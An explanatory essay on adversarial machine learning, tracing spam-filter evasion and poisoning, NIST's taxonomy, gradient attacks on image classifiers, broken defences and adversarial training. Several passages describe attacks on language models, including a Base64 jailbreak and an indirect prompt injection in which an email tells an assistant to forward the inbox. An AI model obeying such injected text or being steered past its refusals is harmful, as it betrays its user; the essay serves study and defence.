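# Securing machine learning and using machine learning for security: two research directions and the case for the first

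## What are the two directions of research?

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program takes its behaviour from examples instead of from rules that an engineer wrote. Research on machine learning and computer security has two directions. ML security studies how attackers can subvert machine learning systems and how engineers can protect them. ML for security uses machine learning as a tool to defend or attack other systems, such as a mailbox or a company network.

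The core research field of ML security is adversarial machine learning, which studies learning systems that face an opponent. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the field's vocabulary for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. They limit the field to attacks that exploit "the statistical, data-based nature of ML systems", and counted more than 11,000 papers on it posted to one preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

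### One spam filter, seen from both sides

A spam filter is a small example of a model: a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into an output. The filter's output is one of two labels, spam or legitimate. A model that sorts inputs into fixed categories like these is a classifier. One of the simplest filters gives every word in its vocabulary a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message:

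score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is that word's weight. Mail that scores above a threshold goes to the junk folder. A training algorithm goes through thousands of messages that people have labelled and adjusts the weights until the filter's classifications match the labels as closely as possible.

Using a trained spam filter to protect a mailbox is ML for security. Suppose the filter adds up word weights and blocks messages that score above a threshold of 2. Training gave "prize" a weight of 2, "claim" 1.5, "invoice" −1 and "meeting" −1.5, and every other word in the message has a weight of zero. A message inviting the reader to claim a prize scores 3.5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds a line that mentions an invoice and a meeting, the score drops to 1 and the message gets through. This attack works without a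 break-in or a bug in the code, and the filter still computes its sum correctly. Research on such attacks, and on filters that withstand them, is ML security. Researchers described attacks on filters that weigh words as early as 2004.

The same ideas apply to much larger systems. Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next, and they usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. An agent is a language model connected to tools. The software around the model carries out the step that the model's output specifies, such as opening a web page or running a command, then includes the result in the next input, and repeats this until the task is done. An agent with access to the filter's mailbox can mistakenly send a message, not just misplace one as the filter might.

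### Stating who the opponent is

Calling a system secure means little without a threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers' goals using categories already used in computer security. An attacker who violates integrity makes the system produce the output they want, as the spammer does. An attack on availability prevents other people from relying on the system, for instance by making a filter junk everyone's legitimate mail. An attack on privacy extracts information that the owner meant to keep private, about the training data or the model itself. For systems that generate text or images, they add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

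Attacks range from white-box, where the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user sees. Most spammers are presumably near the black-box end. Researchers still study white-box attacks because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should also hold against a less informed one. Their definition of white-box also includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence they must beat.

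An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge of the model. Some attackers can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while others can insert material into the training data, alter the parameters, or edit a web page that a language model will later read. Publishing a model's parameters gives every attacker white-box knowledge and the ability to retrain a private copy.

### Attacks along a model's life

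In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the training data to change what the model learns. If a mail provider retrains its filter on users' reports, a spammer with many accounts can mark his own messages as legitimate until the filter gives less weight to the word "prize". Large models can be poisoned in a different way, because developers collect their training data from the open web. Some publishers distribute a data set as a list of web addresses, so an attacker who buys a few of the listed domains can replace what the next developer downloads. A backdoor is a kind of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input contains a pattern that the attacker chose, such as a small square of white pixels in a photograph. Unlike most attacks, a backdoor requires access twice, once to plant the pattern in the training data and again to present it to the finished model.

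Evasion happens after training, when the model is in use. The attacker changes an input so that the model handles it wrongly, as the spammer did with "invoice" and "meeting". An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The standard demonstration in image recognition is a road sign with a few black and white stickers, which a classifier misreads although drivers can still read it. The change is often too slight for a person to see, but the taxonomy's definition does not require this, and a spammer's extra line of text is visible.

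A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. One method is to write the forbidden request in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. A language model may be able to decode the request even though its refusal training included no similar examples.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads, and the model follows them against its user's interest. For example, an attacker might send an email containing instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to forward the contents of the inbox to an outside address. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through one channel. They compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a website takes text that a visitor typed into a form and runs it as a database command. Their glossary also uses "prompt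 injection" for a user typing in text to override the application designer's instructions, and it calls the hidden-text attack "indirect" prompt injection, though the short name commonly means the indirect kind. The distinction matters because the user is usually the victim of indirect prompt injection, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

Extraction is the recovery of training data or model parameters by querying a model. For example, a language model given the opening words of a passage about a private person may return a telephone number from its training text. The word-weighing filter can leak its parameters. If the provider displayed each message's score, a spammer could send himself one-word messages and work out the exact weight of one word from each score. Providers do not normally show the score, but even a verdict of "delivered" or "junked" narrows the possible weights.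 Once the spammer has built his own copy of the filter, he can test new wordings on it unobserved. Extraction is therefore often a step towards evasion, because it gives a black-box attacker close to white-box knowledge of the model.

### The uses of machine learning in security

A spam filter is one example of using machine learning for detection. Other detectors look for malicious programs and PDF files, fake login pages, and intruders' traffic on a network. Detection is harder than it looks because a detector must rarely miss a threat and rarely flag something harmless. Even a filter that wrongly junks only one legitimate message in a thousand loses a thousand messages a day if it handles a million legitimate ones.

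Another branch searches software for flaws before anyone exploits them. The main targets are zero-days, which are flaws unknown to those who could fix them, and language models have recently begun to find some. Vassilev and colleagues mention that defenders could adopt such tools to harden their systems against people who misuse generative models for the same search. Whoever finds a new flaw can use it either to repair the software or to break in.

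Attackers also use their own models to mass-produce phishing messages (fraudulent mail that tricks people into giving up passwords or money) and to create deepfakes (synthetic recordings of real people), according to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*. Goodwin Procter's *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the same draft, also lists autonomous agents that exploit software flaws. These attacks belong to ML for security because the model is the tool and the victim may not own a machine learning system.

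### How NIST draws the line

NIST has drawn the boundary between the two directions in two documents, for different readers. One of them, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, is guidance for organisations on managing the security risks that AI brings. NIST released it as a draft on December 16, 2025, to supplement its general Cybersecurity Framework, and it is voluntary for most organisations. The draft has three focus areas: securing AI system components ("Secure"), conducting AI-enabled cyber defence ("Defend") and thwarting AI-enabled cyber attacks ("Thwart"). For each area, it goes through the framework's six functions, from governing risk to recovering from an incident, and proposes priorities on a scale of 1 to 3.

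Secure corresponds roughly to ML security, and Defend to the defenders' half of ML for security. Thwart fits less neatly because, although it concerns attackers' use of AI, the remedy need not involve machine learning. For example, a finance clerk can thwart a deepfake video call by ringing back on a known number before paying out. The three-way split suits a company deciding what to do, while the two-way split suits a researcher asking what role the learning system plays. NIST draws the three areas as overlapping circles, and a spam filter can involve all three. A company that runs one is defending itself with AI, has to secure the filter against tampering, and may be filtering mail that a language model wrote.

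The public could comment on the draft until January 30, 2026, and Collins (2025), in *NIST Releases Draft AI Cybersecurity Framework for Public Comment*, reported that a fuller public draft would follow in 2026. NIST held three online working sessions on the text in April and May. In autumn 2026 the project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and offered no newer draft. The new initials, SI, stand for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. NIST still makes the two-way distinction almost word for word, describing the domain as "cybersecurity of SI and SI for cybersecurity".

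The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues covers only ML security, and only part of it. It sorts attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of the model's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. It excludes conventional break-ins, which fall under conventional cybersecurity. Suppose a thief steals an administrator's password and switches off the spam filter. The profile's Secure area, which includes infrastructure and supply chains, would cover the theft, but the taxonomy would not, because the thief exploited nothing about how the filter learned. Security tools such as malware detectors do appear in the taxonomy, mostly as targets. The current edition dates from March 2025; NIST posted a corrected file that April and has since noted one more error for a future revision.

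NIST's work on incident response, the procedures an organisation follows after an attack, offers a simpler classification. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) sorts incidents by the role the AI played. The AI may have been the victim or target, or it may have been a deceiver, either making an attacker's phishing more convincing or serving the defender as a honeypot, a decoy that lures intruders.

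### Where security parts from safety

AI safety is the effort to keep AI systems from causing harm, whatever the cause, whereas ML security assumes an intelligent opponent. A spam filter that junks a wedding invitation because of its unusual wording has failed without being attacked, and Vassilev and colleagues put such failures outside their scope. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, similarly divides AI failures into intentional and unintentional ones. Intentional failures include poisoning and model extraction, while unintentional ones include user error and data drift, in which the world changes until the training examples no longer resemble it.

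Having an opponent changes what counts as good performance. Suppose a filter misses one spam message in ten thousand. If spammers ignored the filter, one in ten thousand of their messages would arrive. But a spammer who finds a message that gets through can send it a million times, and then nearly all of his mail arrives. Ordinary testing measures the average error rate, which is almost useless for predicting this. An opponent also responds to repairs, unlike a gradual change in the data, so a defence that stopped last year's attacks may fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

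Security and safety overlap most clearly in jailbreaks. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests for safety reasons, and a jailbreaker is an adversary trying to undo that training. It is unclear from NIST's documents which category jailbreaks belong to. Its taxonomy lists misuse enablement among the attacks on machine learning. But MeriTalk reports that NIST is planning new incident guidance and is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents that involve AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A successful jailbreak could plausibly fall under either part.

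When an agent deletes a mailbox, it may have followed a hidden instruction or misread an innocent request, and the damage is the same. Some protections work whatever the cause. Vassilev and colleagues advise developers to design applications on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. For example, an agent that has permission to read mail but not to delete it cannot empty the mailbox.

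## How did attacks on learning systems become a subject of study?

Research on securing machine learning grew out of the use of machine learning for security. Spam filters and malware detectors were among the first widely used learning systems with opponents who earned money by beating them, so their builders met deliberate attacks early. Between about 2004 and 2013, researchers turned the spammers' tricks into well-defined, measurable problems.

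### Spammers adapt to learning filters

The programmer Paul Graham helped make learning filters popular. In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), he confidently argued that software that recognised spammers' messages would stop them, because they could get round any other barrier but still had to deliver their message. His filter was Bayesian, meaning it combined the probabilities that individual words indicate spam.

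A year later, Graham was receiving spam designed to beat such filters. In *So Far, So Good* (2003), he wrote that spammers could do this only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones, and he thought both methods were failing. Misspelling a bad word backfired because hardly anyone but a spammer writes "V1agra". His filter gave that spelling a spam probability of 0.9998, against 0.9848 for "Viagra". Rewriting the whole message in neutral language might work, but spammers' software couldn't manage it, and Graham wrote that "it would take AI to do that."

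Graham was also confident because the most innocent words in a person's mail, such as friends' names and terms from work, differ for each recipient, and he thought spammers had no way to find them out. But John Graham-Cumming, who wrote a free filter called POPFile, found a way. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two attacks on POPFile that he had presented at a conference in 2004. In one, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the other, he sent 10,000 such messages to a single user, each containing a web bug, a remote image that lets the sender detect when someone has opened the message. He trained a second filter on the results to identify which words had helped, and ended up with a small set that could get spam past that user's filter.

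He considered the second attack impractical, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images defeats it. But the attack showed that spammers can learn hidden information from how a filter responds to their messages.

### Why the filter's statistics stop being true

The word-weighing filter described earlier might give "prize" a weight of 3.0 and "free" a weight of 2.5, with a threshold of 4. A message containing both words scores 5.5 and is blocked. Adding two harmless words with weights of −0.9 and −0.8 lowers the total to 3.8, and the message passes.

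In a naive Bayes filter, the commonest kind at the time, these weights come from counting:

weight of a word = log [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

The fraction compares how often the word appears in spam with how often it appears in legitimate mail. With natural logarithms, a weight of 3.0 means that "prize" is about 20 times as common in spam, and −0.9 means that the first innocent word is about 2.5 times as common in legitimate mail. The filter is called naive because it treats words as independent of each other, which lets it add their weights.

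The counts are correct, because messages with those two innocent words were less likely to be spam in the training mail. The filter fails because its designers assumed that future mail would resemble the training mail. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls this assumption stationarity, meaning that the data a system receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. The usual argument for trusting a low error rate in testing depends on this assumption.

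Ordinary data drift also breaks stationarity, and engineers had learning methods that allowed for it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that these methods let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. An opponent's changes do depend on the classifier. Spammers choose the two innocent words because the filter gives them negative weights, and they would send different mail if the weights were different.

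### A game between filter and spammer

Dalvi and colleagues treated the problem as a game. The spammer gains when a message gets through but loses something with every change, since a message altered too much no longer sells the product. His best move is the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold with the smallest loss, provided that this loss is less than he would gain. In the example above, he needs to lower the score by 1.5, and two words are enough.

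The filter can then account for that move. For each incoming message, it identifies the original spam messages that a cost-minimising spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. A message that scores 3.8 and contains two words that lower its score is now rated much more likely to be spam, because such a spammer would send it in place of the one that scored 5.5.

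They tested this on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the same filter missed all 481. The filter designed to anticipate the spammer's changes missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

The recovery was striking, but the set-up favoured the defender. Each player knew the other's costs, and the spammer assumed he faced an ordinary filter. When the researchers let the two sides keep playing, with the spammer able only to add words, the contest never settled in the version with the heaviest penalty for blocking legitimate mail. Words that the spammer overused stopped helping spam get past the filter, so he dropped them, and after a round without them they looked innocent again.

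Practitioners saw a similar cycle outside the simulation. Zdziarski (2008), a spam filter developer, complained in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?* that machine learning had degenerated into a cat and mouse game, which its supporters thought they had left behind when learning filters became mainstream.

### Learning about a filter by querying it

Daniel Lowd, who worked in the same department as Dalvi, and Christopher Meek of Microsoft Research called it unrealistic to assume that spammers know a filter's weights, and asked how much an attacker could discover by sending test messages. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) gave the attacker one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes, and let him submit others to see whether they passed. His goal is to find a message that passes and differs as little as possible from the one he wants to send, and he doesn't need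 to copy the filter to do that.

In the basic step, the attacker starts with the legitimate message and changes it into the spam message one word at a time. At some point the filter starts to block it, and he has two messages that differ by a single word, one that barely passes and one that is barely blocked. He can then test any other word by adding it to the blocked message. If the message now passes, the word is a good one.

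Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can always find a disguise close to the best one against a linear filter, using a number of queries that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. For filters that register only whether a word is present, deciding whether a given word matters at all is NP-complete, so it can be computationally intractable. Even so, their algorithm finds a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes.

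Lowd and Meek tested their algorithm on spam filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. In more than half of the successful runs, the algorithm disguised a message by changing at most 17% more words than the minimum, and no successful run exceeded the minimum by more than 50%. But the algorithm needed many queries. Against the naive Bayes filter, it sent a median of 261,000 test messages with a dictionary of 23,000 words, and a median of 23,000 messages with a list of 1,000 random words. Lowd and Meek had designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and said that someone who knew the domain could manage with far fewer queries.

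A companion paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005), measured how much feedback from the filter helps an attacker. Without feedback, an attacker can compare public collections of ordinary English and spam, and choose words that are common in the first and rare in the second. Adding up to 150 such words got half of the blocked spam through. An attacker who could send test messages needed only 30 words to do the same. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers had already tried them.

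The two papers also gave early evidence that a more accurate filter can be easier to evade. Lowd and Meek compared naive Bayes with a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up word weights but learns them differently. When both were set to block the same share of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. But it gave some words very large negative weights, and an attacker who could query the filter and had the full dictionary needed a median of 10 changes to beat it, compared with 23 for naive Bayes.

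### Attacks on the training data

Frequent retraining helped in Lowd and Meek's preliminary tests, since a filter soon learns that spammers have started using a word. But retraining also gives spammers a way to influence what the filter learns. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam in a filter's training set. The filter came to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. In one test, the share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67%, so users lost more legitimate mail.

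Graham-Cumming tried the reverse, with a filter that retrained itself on its own classifications. He flooded it with spam messages that each contained one meaningless eight-letter word, to dilute the evidence against every real spam word. The attack worked, but took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 real ones delivered. He called all of these attacks "poisoning", including those that only add words to a message, which researchers now call evasion.

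Barreno and colleagues brought order to this. They classified attacks on a learning system by three properties:

- **Influence.** A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and probes or analyses the finished system.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one message or a small set, while an indiscriminate attack succeeds with any message that works.
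- **Security violation.** An attack violates either integrity or availability, two of the goals in NIST's later taxonomy.

Adding good words after sending test queries is an exploratory integrity attack, and the experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd is a causative availability attack. The scheme also helped identify attacks that few people had tried. In a targeted causative availability attack, for example, a company could fill spam with the words that a third firm is likely to use in a bid and send it to a rival, so that the rival's filter learns to treat the bid as spam.

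Their running example was a system that detects intrusions on a network, and they used "attack" only for an attack on the learner and "intrusion" for a break-in to a computer. This distinction corresponds to the one between ML security and ML for security. Their proposed defences included randomising the classifier's boundary and limiting how closely it fits the training data. They called these ideas speculative and noted that a learner that relies less on its data gives an attacker less influence but also adapts more slowly when the data really do change.

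Researchers continued to use this classification. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues used it in *The Security of Machine Learning* (2010) to guide attacks on SpamBayes, a popular spam filter, and Biggio, Nelson and Laskov used its division between causative and exploratory attacks in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012). By 2011 the subject was called adversarial machine learning, and its researchers were studying privacy as well as evasion and poisoning.

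### Gradients against nonlinear classifiers

Nearly all evasion work until then concerned linear classifiers, in which a word has the same weight in every message. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one feature depends on the others, so an attacker has no fixed list of good words to discover. Some researchers hoped this made nonlinear classifiers safer.

Biggio and Roli recount how that hope failed in *Wild Patterns*, their 2018 history of the field. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and then attacked it. Against a nonlinear version, their most aggressive attack worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

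Biggio and his co-authors noticed that the attack suited linear classifiers, and asked what would happen with one designed for nonlinear ones. They wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

minimise f(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max

Here x is the original file described as a list of numbers, x′ is the altered version, f is the classifier's score for maliciousness, and d measures how much the attacker has changed. The gradient of f at the current x′ gives the direction in which small changes alter the score fastest. The attacker takes a small step that lowers the score, recalculates the gradient and repeats, staying within the limit, and does not need to invert anything. In effect, the gradient gives the attacker a new set of word weights at every step. Altered malware must also still do its job, and one way to ensure this is to add code that never runs.

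The method worked against nonlinear support vector machines (a standard type of classifier) and neural networks, including on images of handwritten digits. An attacker without access to the target could train a substitute classifier on similar data, attack the substitute, and expect the result to work on the target with high probability. Šrndić and Laskov later used the method and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all. Their first result had shown only that the detector resisted an attack that wasn't designed for it.

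### The dispute over who came first

Biggio and Roli date the first work on attacks against learning systems to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and mention that other researchers had used fake fingerprints to fool biometric systems even earlier. Interest grew quickly after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep networks (neural networks with many layers) misidentify objects in pictures after changes too small for people to see. Many newer papers treated 2014 as the subject's beginning, which Biggio and Roli call the field's main misconception. They also list ideas that newcomers rediscovered, including attacks through a substitute classifier and attacks that follow the gradient in repeated steps.

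Biggio has a personal stake in this complaint, since his own 2013 paper is among those he thinks people overlooked, but the dates support him. The field had a workshop at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2007, and an annual workshop on AI and security had reached its tenth edition by 2017.

The newcomers probably didn't neglect the earlier work deliberately. Many arrived with the boom in neural networks and had never worked on spam or fraud. *SoK* (2018), a survey of security and privacy in machine learning by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, found the work "fragmented across several research communities", with no shared vocabulary. Not everyone ignored the earlier work, since *SoK* based its threat model on previous ones and kept the term "exploratory" for attacks on a finished model.

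The newcomers did add something. Biggio and Roli describe the gradient attacks of 2013 and 2014 as parallel discoveries that began from different questions. Biggio's group wanted to get malicious files past a detector. Szegedy and colleagues had no attacker in mind and were trying to understand what deep networks learn. They looked for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

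In this formula, f(x) is the label the network assigns. They expected the background or the shape of the object to change, and were surprised to find almost no visible difference. The work on spam had given no reason to expect this. The words a spammer adds are easy to see, and it is not surprising that they fool a filter that only counts words. These networks, however, were among the best available at recognising objects.

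Their formula also misled many researchers, in Biggio and Roli's view, into thinking that an adversarial example must involve the smallest possible change. The smallest change that works is a good measure of how unstable a network is. But a spammer who can add 20 words to a message has no reason to stop at the two that barely get it through, since a slightly stricter filter would catch it.

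## What did the decade of adversarial examples achieve?

From 2013 until about 2022, most research in adversarial machine learning concerned image classifiers. Researchers wanted to know why a tiny change to a picture makes a neural network misidentify the object in it, and how to prevent this. They learned to test defences properly and built classifiers that resist many small changes. But these classifiers make more mistakes on ordinary pictures, and even the best misclassifies about a quarter of attacked pictures on the standard benchmark.

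### Why image classifiers became the main subject

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made every network they studied misclassify every image they tried by changing each image in a barely visible way. AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising photographs, labelled every picture in one altered set "ostrich".

Random noise did much less damage than crafted changes. When the researchers added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still got 51% right. Crafted changes about a sixteenth of that size reduced accuracy to zero. Some of the crafted changes also worked on networks they weren't made for. A smaller network misclassified 20% of the digits altered to fool a larger one, though it had made no errors on the originals.

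The problem was also convenient to study. A change too small to notice doesn't alter what a picture shows, so researchers could keep the original label without having to judge the right answer again. They had public image collections, and anyone who could train a network already had the software to attack it. David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, projected in *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (2018) that about 1,240 papers on adversarial examples would appear that year.

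### How tiny changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues had looked for the smallest change that alters a network's answer. Most later work gave the attacker a fixed budget instead, and asked how much damage he could do within it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, write the attacker's problem as:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

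Here x is the image as a list of numbers, y is its correct label and δ is the change. L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, and an attacker uses the same calculation to adjust the image so that the loss rises. The bound ε limits the size of the change. The most common measure of size, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value, so the attacker may change every value by up to ε. Another measure, ℓ2, is the straight-line distance between the original and changed lists of numbers. Digital images usually store brightness in steps from 0 to 255, and a standard bound is 8/255, or eight steps, about 3% of the range.

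*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. A linear model adds up weighted inputs, as the spam filter does. The attacker adds ε to every value with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every value with a negative one, so all the changes push the score the same way. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the score shifts by ε × m × n.

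A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. With an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 8/255 per value, the shift is:

(8/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 47

Each value contributes only about 0.0003. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, because about half of them would push the score the wrong way. If every weight had a size of 0.01, random changes would typically shift the score by about 0.12. An attacker can therefore spread the change over a photograph's 150,528 values and keep each change too small to notice.

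Deep networks aren't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave nearly linearly because designers build them from parts that are easy to train. This suggested a quick attack, the fast gradient sign method:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

The attacker calculates one gradient and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method caused a network trained on handwritten digits to misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The changes were visible but left the digits readable. The researchers also changed a network's answer on a photograph by moving each value by about one brightness step.

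The linear account explains a lot, but theorists are still working on why adversarial examples exist. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes earlier work on the question as "some attempts to explain the phenomenon".

### Defences and how they failed

Researchers judge a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right after an attack. But an attack solves the maximisation problem only approximately, so when it fails, either no harmful change exists within the bound or the attack missed one. A reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, which Gilmer and colleagues note is NP-hard to calculate in general.

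Some researchers built defences to detect altered images. Evans's group ran each image through the network before and after simplifying it, for instance by reducing the number of brightness levels. If the outputs differed too much, the detector flagged the image. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.2% of altered images and flagged fewer than 4% of legitimate ones. But the attacker in that test didn't know about the detector. An adaptive attacker can search for an image that fools the classifier while keeping the outputs close. Evans reported that such an attacker succeeded in up to 68% of attempts when the size of the change was unlimited.

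Carlini and Wagner broke many detectors with adaptive attacks in 2017. Gilmer and colleagues explain that any fixed method of altering images leaves a statistical pattern that a detector can learn, so a defender who moves second has a large advantage. That advantage disappears if the attacker can study the detector and choose a new method.

Other defences left the harmful changes in place but made them harder to find. For example, a designer can add a step that rounds the input values, so that the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. The attacker can get around this by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation and following its gradient instead. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified signs that a defence merely obscures the gradient. One is that the defence appears stronger against an attacker who knows more. The test must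 then be faulty, because the attacker could always ignore the extra knowledge. By Gilmer and colleagues' count, Carlini, Wagner and Athalye had shown by mid-2018 that 18 published defences were weaker than reported.

The pattern continued after researchers knew about it. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences held between 2018 and 2020. They broke all of them, reducing robust accuracy to roughly 0%, according to Carlini's slides for *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*. Nicholas Carlini, then a security researcher at Google, quotes a reviewer who complained that the attacks contained nothing new. In his view, the lack of novelty was the point, because the designers could have broken their own defences with published methods, a problem he called "methodological".

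In a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini demonstrated how little work it could take to break a defence. He ran the code for one recently published at IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference. The classifier got 92% of ordinary pictures right, and when he ran the designers' own attack on a sample, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that makes a classifier more accurate is probably moving in the wrong direction, so he reversed it by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

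### Training on attacks

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training. At each step, the training program calculates a harmful change to each image, using the model as it currently stands. It then adjusts the parameters so that the model gives the altered image its correct label. The attacks improve as the model does, and the whole procedure solves two problems at once:

minimise over the parameters: the average, over training images, of the largest L(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

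Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early version with their one-step attack. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and a larger network trained this way also made fewer errors on unaltered digits than their earlier network. Training on random noise of the same size barely helped, leaving error rates of 86% to 90% under attack. Madry and colleagues (2018) later trained against a stronger attack that takes many small steps.

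Their model is a useful starting point for measuring progress on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences that tests each one with the same set of attacks. The 2018 figures in the table below come from a late-2020 edition of the ranking, *RobustBench: a standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, and the rest come from newer tables. All figures are for changes of up to 8/255 per value.

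| CIFAR-10 classifier | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Leader in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Leader in 2024 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

No newer model seems to have overtaken the 2024 leaders. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models in this category, and the most recent dated from 2024. It ranks a different 2024 model, MeanSparse, first at 75.28%, whereas RobustBench ranks that model second at 73.10%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the RobustBench leader has an accuracy of 59.68% under attack, although the bound there is only 4/255.

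### The price in accuracy

The table understates how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose. It shows a gap of about one percentage point, but the 2024 leader has 94 layers and the ordinary classifier has only 28. Bunzel compared the robust models with the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which gets 99.5% right, and found that they trailed it by 12 points on average. The ten most robust models trailed it by an average of 5.9 points.

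Comparing models of the same design gives a better estimate of how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy. Bunzel reports an average drop of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. More than half of the CIFAR-10 matches use a related design because no figure existed for the exact one, but the exact matches alone give a similar drop of 7.9 points.

The linear example suggests one reason why adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. An attacker can shift the score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. A picture is safe only if its score clears the threshold by more than that, which is 47 in the example. Adversarial training therefore tends to shrink the weights and stop the model from relying on thousands of faint clues, even though those clues help it classify ordinary pictures.

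Whether robustness is worth the loss of accuracy on unattacked inputs depends on how often attacks occur. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a calculation in which one robust model is better than an ordinary one only if attacks make up at least 7.1% of inputs. The same reasoning applied to the table gives a break-even point of about 15% for the 2018 model and 1.5% for the 2024 leader. If the ordinary classifier instead gets 99.5% of unattacked inputs right and fails every attack, the leader's break-even point is about 7%. These figures show real progress, as long as attackers stay within the 8/255 limit.

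### Defences with a proof

Adversarial training offers no guarantee, since a better attack may always appear. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. One such method, randomised smoothing, is simple enough to apply to large networks. The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes a majority vote. A small change to the original picture can shift the vote only slightly, so a large majority is safe. Cohen and colleagues (2019) proved that if a proportion p of noisy copies gives the winning label, and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of:

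R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and 90% of the copies agree. Then R is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 moves the picture a distance of 1.74. This is larger than R, so the proof doesn't cover every change that the RobustBench attacks may make. It would cover them all if about 99.97% of the copies agreed.

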